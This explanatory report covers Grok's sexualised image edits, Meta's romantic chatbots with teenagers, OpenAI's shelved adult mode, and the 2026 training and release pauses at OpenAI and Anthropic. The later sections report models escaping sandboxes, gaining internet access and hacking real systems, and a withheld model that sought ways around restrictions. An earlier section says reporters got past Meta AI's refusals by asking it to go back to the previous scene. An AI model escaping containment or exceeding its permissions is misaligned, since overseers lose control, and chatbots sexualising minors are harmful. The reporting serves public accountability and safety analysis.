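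X first limited image editing to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse. By mid-January it had blocked users everywhere from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothes, but it blocked newly generated pictures of this kind only where they were illegal. The separate Grok app was slower to change. Nine reporters tested it after X announced the new limits and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters said the subjects did not consent, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. xAI has since advertised for more safety staff.

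### The regulators

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In a 14 October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

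The investigation covers X but not the Grok app. Ofcom has warned that British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. So Ofcom has less power over the Grok app, where Reuters found the fault still present, than over X.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January, and it was still pending in early December 2026. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so the law required X to include it. If the Commission agrees, it will have found that X bypassed a legally required review, not just a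 company policy.

In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation, and a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Authorities in India and Malaysia also acted. An EU ban on AI tools that "nudify" people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it, since the existing law still had not produced a decision almost a year after the pictures appeared.

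### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court. He joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety, and that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused to put safety mechanisms in place. Ba allegedly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Kim is seeking damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report.

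xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and at that point no court had tested the claims. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when bad publicity could do the company most damage. He had also just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Both facts give readers a reason to look for supporting evidence, such as the slides for the presentation or messages from Ba, but neither makes the claim false.

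Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) discussed Kim's lawsuit alongside the undressing scandal. The passages of the lawsuit that journalists quoted concern discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, and Kim left three months before xAI added the editing tools to X. His case may therefore show how xAI treated people who raised concerns, but it is not evidence of a warning about sexual pictures.

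His complaint also conflicts with the press accounts of Musk's role. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions, whereas Gold's source described Musk himself pushing against guardrails. Both could be true if Musk wanted tests for weapons but looser rules on nudity. Kim may also have had a legal or tactical reason to blame his supervisor rather than the owner.

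### Why the fixes took so long

Microsoft took a little over three months after Jones's first report to make the changes of March 2024. xAI introduced its restrictions in mid-January 2026, seven months after the widely read complaint of June 2025 but only about three weeks after the flood of pictures began. Both companies moved quickly once the publicity was bad enough, so engineering probably didn't cause the earlier delays.

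Better safeguards already existed in both cases. Jones said that ChatGPT, which used the same OpenAI model, had its own protections against many of the faults he found in Microsoft's tool. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN in relation to Grok that a company can scan a picture for children and make the AI more cautious if there is a child in it. He added that this slows replies, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

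A filter can block a surprisingly large number of harmless pictures. Suppose that 5,000 of every million editing requests would sexualise a child, and that a filter catches 95 percent of them but wrongly blocks 2 percent of everything else. It stops 4,750 harmful pictures and 19,900 harmless ones, or about four harmless pictures for each harmful one. An executive who hears mainly from annoyed customers may conclude that the filter censors too much. Most people would accept four wrongly refused pictures to prevent one sexual picture of a child, but someone at the company has to make that judgement and defend it.

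There is little evidence that competition explains Microsoft's delay. O'Brien notes that the success of DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT put commercial pressure on Microsoft to release its own tools. That pressure helps explain the launch, but not the refusal to change an age rating a year later. Jones used competition as an argument for acting, pointing out that Google had just suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Poor handling of reports and a reluctance to spoil an advertising campaign fit the known facts better, though no internal document confirms either explanation.

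At xAI, competition and the looser rules are hard to separate, because the company used the rules to compete. Grok had long trailed ChatGPT in the app-store rankings. Two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk championed a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot. In August 2025 he publicly argued that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS to succeed. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. But Musk also objected to "censorship" on principle, and he might have chosen the same rules if Grok had been the market leader.

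The scandal did not obviously hurt the business at first. Worldwide downloads of Grok were 72 percent higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, and the app entered Apple's top ten. Some people may have downloaded it for other features or out of curiosity about the news. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. No court has found that he did, and the rise in downloads would not prove it.

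## Romantic and sexual chatbots at Meta and OpenAI

xAI was not the only company to see sexual content as a way to attract users. Meta allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with teenagers, and OpenAI announced an erotic version of ChatGPT for adults. Safety staff objected at both companies. Meta released its chatbots anyway and tightened the limits later, while OpenAI delayed its plan twice and then shelved it.

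### Why companies want chatbot companions

A companion chatbot plays a character with a name, picture and personality, and people talk to it more for company than for help with a task. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes such characters will be the future of social media, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta paid some celebrities up to seven figures for the right to use their voices. Its product staff tried to interest users in chatbots for planning holidays or helping with history homework, but people still used the characters mainly for companionship.

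Other evidence suggests strong demand. Fortune (2025) cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. It also cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5 percent of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. A senator's letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2025) cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which nearly three in four teenagers had used AI companions.

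A user who comes back every evening to talk to the same character is very valuable to a company that earns money from attention, but OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users suggested that heavy use can also be a bad sign. One Meta employee wrote that the mental health effects of such relationships were largely unknown and that the company should not test them on young people, whose brains were still developing. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies children and technology at the University of Michigan, told the Journal that rigorous research on young people and AI characters was probably at least a year away.

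### How Meta loosened its limits

Meta's chatbots avoided sexual content at first, which suited apps that serve all ages and depend on advertisers. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants found it much harder to make Meta's chatbot misbehave than its rivals'. It was also more boring, a complaint people had made about Meta's BlenderBot the year before. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta began to allow explicit content in romantic role-play, according to people familiar with the episode.

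The same people told the Journal that staff warned against the change, saying it would let children use bots willing to act out sex and let adults use sexualised characters who were supposed to be children. Meta went ahead with it. An employee later wrote in an internal note that red teamers could get inappropriate content within a few prompts, even after telling the chatbot they were 13.

Starting in January 2025, the newspaper tested these warnings in hundreds of conversations. Meta AI, the company's main assistant, took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

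Meta called the tests manipulative and said the behaviour was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The tests showed that a 13-year-old could have such a conversation, as staff had warned, though not how often teenagers did. Meta then blocked sexual role-play in Meta AI for accounts registered to minors. Shortly before publication, reporters found that the assistant still often took part in such role-play with users who said they were underage. The block also doesn't cover teenagers who registered as adults.

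### Zuckerberg's decisions in the New Mexico documents

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. The state later obtained internal emails and messages about Meta's companion chatbots, and a filing that became public on 26 January 2026 quoted some of them. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta released the chatbots in early 2024 and that several of the internal warnings date from around that time.

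In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, was concerned that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, and predicted a backlash.

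Named, senior people gave these specific warnings. Zuckerberg's decisions are less certain, because he wrote none of the documents the state cited and the evidence is other people's accounts of his views.

| When | What Zuckerberg reportedly decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After Defcon, 2023 | The team was playing it too safe | Unnamed people, in The Wall Street Journal |
| February 2024 | Block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and bar adults from romances with underage characters | Message from an employee, in Reuters |
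| 20 February 2024 | Be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have racier conversations | Summary of a meeting, in Reuters |
| March 2024 | No parental controls | Messages between two employees, in Reuters |
| Before late 2024 | No rule limiting companions to older teenagers | Unnamed people, in The Wall Street Journal |
| Late 2024 | Bar registered teenagers from characters that users had made | Employees and documents from the time, in The Wall Street Journal |

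Zuckerberg apparently accepted Sinha's warning, since according to the February message he opposed romances between adults and underage characters. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, relied on this passage when he accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". Yet in April 2025 adults could still have romantic role-play with bots that described themselves as high-school students. The Journal had shown Meta transcripts from one sexualised schoolgirl character in February, and that character was still available two months later. Either nobody carried out Zuckerberg's instruction or the company changed its mind.

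The request for parental controls is a clearer case of an overruled warning. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI refused, "stating Mark decision". The employee wrote this at the time and had no reason to expect that a court would see it. But the message is only second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. Meta denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

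The last decision in the table shows that staff could still change the product. Safety employees had given up on removing romantic conversation entirely, because Zuckerberg's views made that impossible. They focused on protecting minors, gained the support of more senior executives and won a partial ban before any newspaper reported the problem. Meta AI remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

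### The written rules

Meta also had a rulebook for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. Reuters obtained the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which was more than 200 pages long. *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' copy of the August 2025 Reuters report, quotes a rule that it was acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one approved example, a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

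According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children. Stone said these passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta left in other passages that Reuters had questioned and declined to share the new version.

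Stone's explanation is possible for a single example, because few executives read every line of a 200-page manual before approving it. It is harder to accept for the whole approach, because someone had thought about where to draw a line between sensual and sexual language about children and had written examples for both sides. *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that a Meta representative told Engadget the passages were hypotheticals, not actual policy. But a manual for training chatbots works largely through hypothetical examples, so this defence does not help Meta much.

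The rulebook establishes what Meta's departments approved, but not why they approved it or whether Zuckerberg ever saw it.

The evidence about motive is weaker. Employees told the Journal that in the autumn of 2024 Zuckerberg criticised managers for moving too slowly, asked why the bots needed such strict limits, and said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." This suggests that he feared losing another new market to competitors, but he said it well after Meta had loosened the rules, so it is only indirect evidence about the earlier decision. The meeting summary from February 2024 records a different reason, that the "narrative" should rest on "general principles of choice and non-censorship". That wording could describe Zuckerberg's beliefs or how he wanted Meta to present the policy.

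The Wall Street Journal found that Google's Gemini and the free version of ChatGPT appeared stricter than Meta's chatbots about romantic role-play with characters of high-school age. If Meta was responding to competition, then, it was not copying its largest rivals. The companies offering sexual companions were mostly start-ups.

### The verdict and teenagers' access

US Senator Hawley (2025) responded to the rulebook immediately, writing to Zuckerberg on 15 August 2025 to demand that Meta preserve its records for an investigation. Senator Markey (2025) also responded, complaining that the company had disregarded his warning two years earlier about chatbots and young people. A coalition of 28 state attorneys general had already demanded answers from Meta in May, after the Journal's article, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to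 Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025).

In October 2025 Meta announced the kind of parental controls that staff had requested in early 2024. Parents would be able to block particular characters or switch off private chats with all of them, but not with Meta AI (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Reuters, *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally*, 2026). Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that the suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software flagged as suspected teenagers.

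The New Mexico trial began ten days after the announcement. In a statement included in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a Meta spokesperson gave a technical reason for the suspension: the company was developing new characters for everyone and did not want to build the parental controls twice. That would explain why Meta didn't add controls to the old characters, but not why it had let teenagers use them without controls until then.

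On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million.

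Chatbots were a small part of the case. The judge had told jurors to count how many under-18s had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, so the $375 million is not a fine for romantic chatbots. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state's summary of its victory, does not mention chatbots.

In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico noted that Meta had spent much of the trial arguing that teenagers get around safety tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. The court considered misuse foreseeable. It ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from simulating such interactions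 with a minor. These passages do not discuss Zuckerberg's decisions, so the judgment does not settle who overruled the safety staff.

Meta said it would appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the new measures (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The combined $942 million is also small for a company of Meta's size. Its advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), so it takes in $942 million in about a day and a half.

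Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with 51 other attorneys general, subject to court approval. Torrez regretted that the agreement lacked New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he was already working with state lawmakers on bills that would cover chatbots.

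### OpenAI's adult mode

Altman announced on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. He did so without telling his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI was anxious about competitors that month, but no available account gives this as his reason. Jessica Ji, a researcher who spoke to Fortune, thought the company had seen "a strong demand signal from users" and was in a difficult position.

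The outside advisers OpenAI had chosen for its wellbeing board unanimously opposed the plan. Their concerns included compulsive use and emotional dependence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. One adviser warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". By then, families had sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long conversations with GPT-4o.

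An adult mode also needs a reliable way to keep children out. OpenAI's age-detection system mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases, and roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate held for all of them, the number of minors with access to erotic conversations would be

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million.

Fewer would use it, but even if only one in 20 did, 600,000 minors would be having such conversations. Reducing the error rate to 1 percent would still leave a million with access. OpenAI could reduce the number further by treating users whose age is in doubt as minors until they prove they are adults, as the New Mexico court ordered Meta to do. That would shut out more adults, who would have to provide an identity document to get access.

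Some employees objected too. The most senior known critic was Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). TechRadar reported that OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was unrelated to any concerns she had raised.

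These accounts all come from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and none includes evidence that would settle the dispute. Beiermeister's opposition and the timing of her dismissal make retaliation plausible, but a company can also have a genuine complaint against someone who disagrees with its plans. Dataconomy notes that other employees had raised concerns about the feature's effect on certain users. Her dismissal may have discouraged some colleagues from speaking up, but employees' objections were still among the reasons later given for stopping the project.

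Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had planned to release adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI postponed it but insisted for a time that it was still coming. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 25 March that the company had shelved it indefinitely after two delays in five months. Investors and employees had worried about the effect of sexual AI content on society. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI now wanted to wait for long-term research.

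OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week, so the decision may also have been part of a general cutback on side projects. The reports don't make clear whether the advisers, the investors or the faulty age checks mattered most.

In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile released a version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. In October, Common Sense Media found that the teen version's guardrails did not work as promised, according to Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026). This is a bad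 sign for adult mode, which would also need dependable protections for teenagers.

### Why Meta launched and OpenAI held back

Staff at both companies objected before release, so the timing of the warnings does not explain the difference. At Meta, the objections came from the heads of child safety policy and global safety. Meta's staff arguably had the stronger case, because Meta was preparing to let minors use romantic chatbots, while OpenAI intended to exclude minors but was struggling to do so.

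Publicity is a better explanation. Altman announced adult mode months before it was due, so advisers, investors and journalists could object while OpenAI could still easily cancel it. Meta changed an internal rule that the public did not learn about until the Journal's article, more than a year after the launch, so parents could not object before then. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention romantic role-play.

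Most of the restrictions Meta is known to have added after the launch followed outside pressure. The company changed Meta AI when the Journal presented its findings, and rewrote the rulebook when Reuters asked about it. The exception was the partial ban of late 2024, which took a long internal campaign.

The legal risks had also grown. In early 2024 a chatbot company could regard lawsuits over romantic conversations as a remote possibility. Two years later OpenAI was defending itself in court over GPT-4o, and Meta was on trial in New Mexico. The jury's verdict against Meta came one day before the report that OpenAI had shelved adult mode. That was probably too late to have influenced the decision, but OpenAI's executives could have followed the trial since February. OpenAI doesn't mention the trial in any reported statement, and no regulator or court is known to have ordered it to shelve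 adult mode. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters more than six months before a judge told it to restrict its chatbots.

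## Releases that were delayed, limited or stopped

OpenAI shelved adult mode after announcing it. Companies had delayed or limited releases before. Google kept LaMDA mostly away from the public, and OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 and launched GPT-4o without some of its voice and video features. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and stopped some of the work on their strongest models. But developers have long argued that holding a product back can be less responsible than releasing it.

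### The argument for early release

When Microsoft presented the new Bing, Satya Nadella said it was important to develop AI "with human preferences and societal norms". He added that nobody could do this in a lab and that it had to happen "out in the world" (Fortune, 2023).

Nadella's argument goes further than the usual defence, that laboratory tests miss faults. An engineer can check a chatbot's answer about a company's profit margin against the company's accounts, but no test will establish how blunt the chatbot should be with someone who has written a bad poem, or which jokes people in Mumbai will find insulting. If Nadella is right, developers need real users to find out both what good behaviour is and how often the model falls short of it.

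Supporters of iterative deployment also think that society needs practice with AI. If developers had kept their chatbots private until 2026, schools, courts and security teams would have had to deal with very strong models without any experience of weak ones. Early release also means that models' mistakes come to light while the stakes are fairly low.

These are good reasons to release a model early, but they favour a small release over a large one. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each day, one harmed user in ten complains, and the company notices the problem after five complaints. By then about 50 people have come to harm, however many users the product has. Suppose also that the repair takes three days. In a trial with 100,000 users, the company needs five days to notice the fault, and another 30 people come to harm during the repair, which makes 80 in all. In a release to 100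 million users, the company notices within minutes, but the fault harms another 30,000 people before the repair is ready. The company learns the same thing from both releases. (A fault that affects one user in ten million would probably stay hidden in the small trial, so a company can't learn everything this way.)

Critics reply that early release turns users into test subjects who never agreed to take part. People who joined Bing's waiting list in 2023 had asked for an unfinished product, but ChatGPT's users automatically received the April 2025 update that made it more flattering. Every software company changes its products without asking each customer, and a developer can cite this to defend rearranging a menu, but it is a poor defence of a change that may encourage someone to stop taking medication. Users' consent would not always be enough, since the women whose photographs people altered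 with Grok may never have used it.

Nadella's argument also depends on models being safe in the lab and risky only once they are released. This became harder to believe in the summer of 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A developer can therefore cause harm with a model it has never released.

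### Pausing training and holding back a product

Withholding a finished model from customers protects the public from misuse and faulty answers, but the company's employees may still use the model, including to build the next one. If a company pauses training, it stops making a model stronger while its existing products stay on sale. The pause reduces the danger that a model escapes during its development and gives staff time to prepare before a stronger one exists.

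OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capabilities, and also during development if the capabilities are "critical".

The two companies took both kinds of measure in the second half of 2026.

| Announced | What the company stopped | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Some training runs | Two weeks | A security incident and a new model's possible hacking abilities |
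| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough |

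On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing work on a model called Astra because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave a second reason, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety work. The pause covered only some training runs, according to *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026), and Axios put its length at two weeks.

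OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the first statement. Nobody outside the company can calculate how long the concern about hacking delayed the launch unless they know the original planned date.

The September pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it lasted eleven days and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service that lets other firms build on OpenAI's models kept running. After the pause, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

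GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an internal warning stopping a release. OpenAI held the model back because of security concerns its own researchers had raised, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which makes an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) more useful but may also lead it to look for ways around restrictions it should respect. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's managers had set aside their testers' doubts about an update because users liked it. OpenAI didn't say in its account of the Astra delay whether anyone had argued for launching.

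OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against the delay, though these don't show that its safety reason was false. It announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful publicity. But AI executives were also due at the White House that day, with the industry under pressure over the misuse of its models, so looking cautious had some value too. Demand for Astra had already strained OpenAI's computers so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that cannot serve more customers loses less by postponing a product.

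### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

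Anthropic had not begun to train the model, so it could hardly have been about to release it, but several headlines described the delay to pretraining as a delayed release, including Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The essay separately reports that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were below the standard it thought stronger models needed. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Customers could still use its existing models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

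The halt to releases probably costs Anthropic more immediately, because it postpones sales of models that may already exist. It also has no end date. "Until the filters improve" is a sensible condition, but Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. If the company published a target, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter must catch, outsiders could judge whether it had kept its word.

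Readers of the forum LessWrong wondered whether the training delay was genuine. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another answered that the company was making other sacrifices, in particular moving researchers to safety work. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A transfer on that scale would be hard to fake because the employees would know. The transfers are therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than the six-week pause, which outsiders can't check.

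Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest stock-market launch on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not prove that investors liked the caution, because some people may have bought shares in response to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. But it does weaken the claim that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

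### How much time the delays bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. They thought this was a slight underestimate.

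Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, whereas the forecasters asked when anybody would have dangerous AI. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic a large part of its lead. It may still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's researchers continue to develop new methods with the models they already have, and its competitors carry on as before.

The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that relies on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. It also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it.

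Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

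Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it does not grow much larger because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". Neither analysis supports a gain that large from his proposal, but the two are not independent, since Gould and Bostock based their calculation on the AI Futures Project's own model.

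On these figures, even a two-week waiting period slows AI progress more than a six-week delay to one training run does. This is because the waiting period slows the use of AI to build better AI, which the forecasters consider the main source of acceleration and which continues during a training delay.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase it. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

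OpenAI's reasoning depends on how much harm its own model would add. If anybody can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's chatbot, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request, while its filters still annoy customers with harmless requests. The reasoning is sound in the extreme case where the rival's model is equally capable, free and easy to find. It is weaker if the rival has few users, or if a regulator might soon force the rival to fix its model. OpenAI would then have given hundreds of millions of people access to help they might never have found elsewhere.

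Critics of such clauses fear a race to the bottom. If safeguards were scored out of 100, OpenAI's normal rule might require 90. If a rival then released a dangerous model with a score of 40, OpenAI could drop to 41, provided the other conditions were met, and still be the more careful company. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not lower each other's safeguards this way, because each would have to stay above the other. But a third company that followed no rule would lower the minimum for everyone else. OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions for lowering its safeguards had been met.

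The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to stop training stronger models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and no longer promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

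This argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it knew it had rivals and made the promise anyway. Critics can fairly object that a commitment to stop matters most when competitors are racing, which is when the new policy allows the company to continue. In defence of the change, a promise that a company will break under pressure may be worse than no promise, because governments and employees may rely on it.

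Anthropic's delay in November came nine months after it gave up the stricter commitment. The delay shows that a company can hold back a release without a binding rule, though it is then also free to change its mind.

### Whether a company can hold back alone

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader gave a simple version of the case against stopping alone. Suppose that the development of powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company leads it, and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. If the careful company has an even chance of leading, then by staying in the race it raises the overall chance to

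0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

If it leaves, the chance is 60 percent. So it should stay, even though it considers the whole enterprise dangerous.

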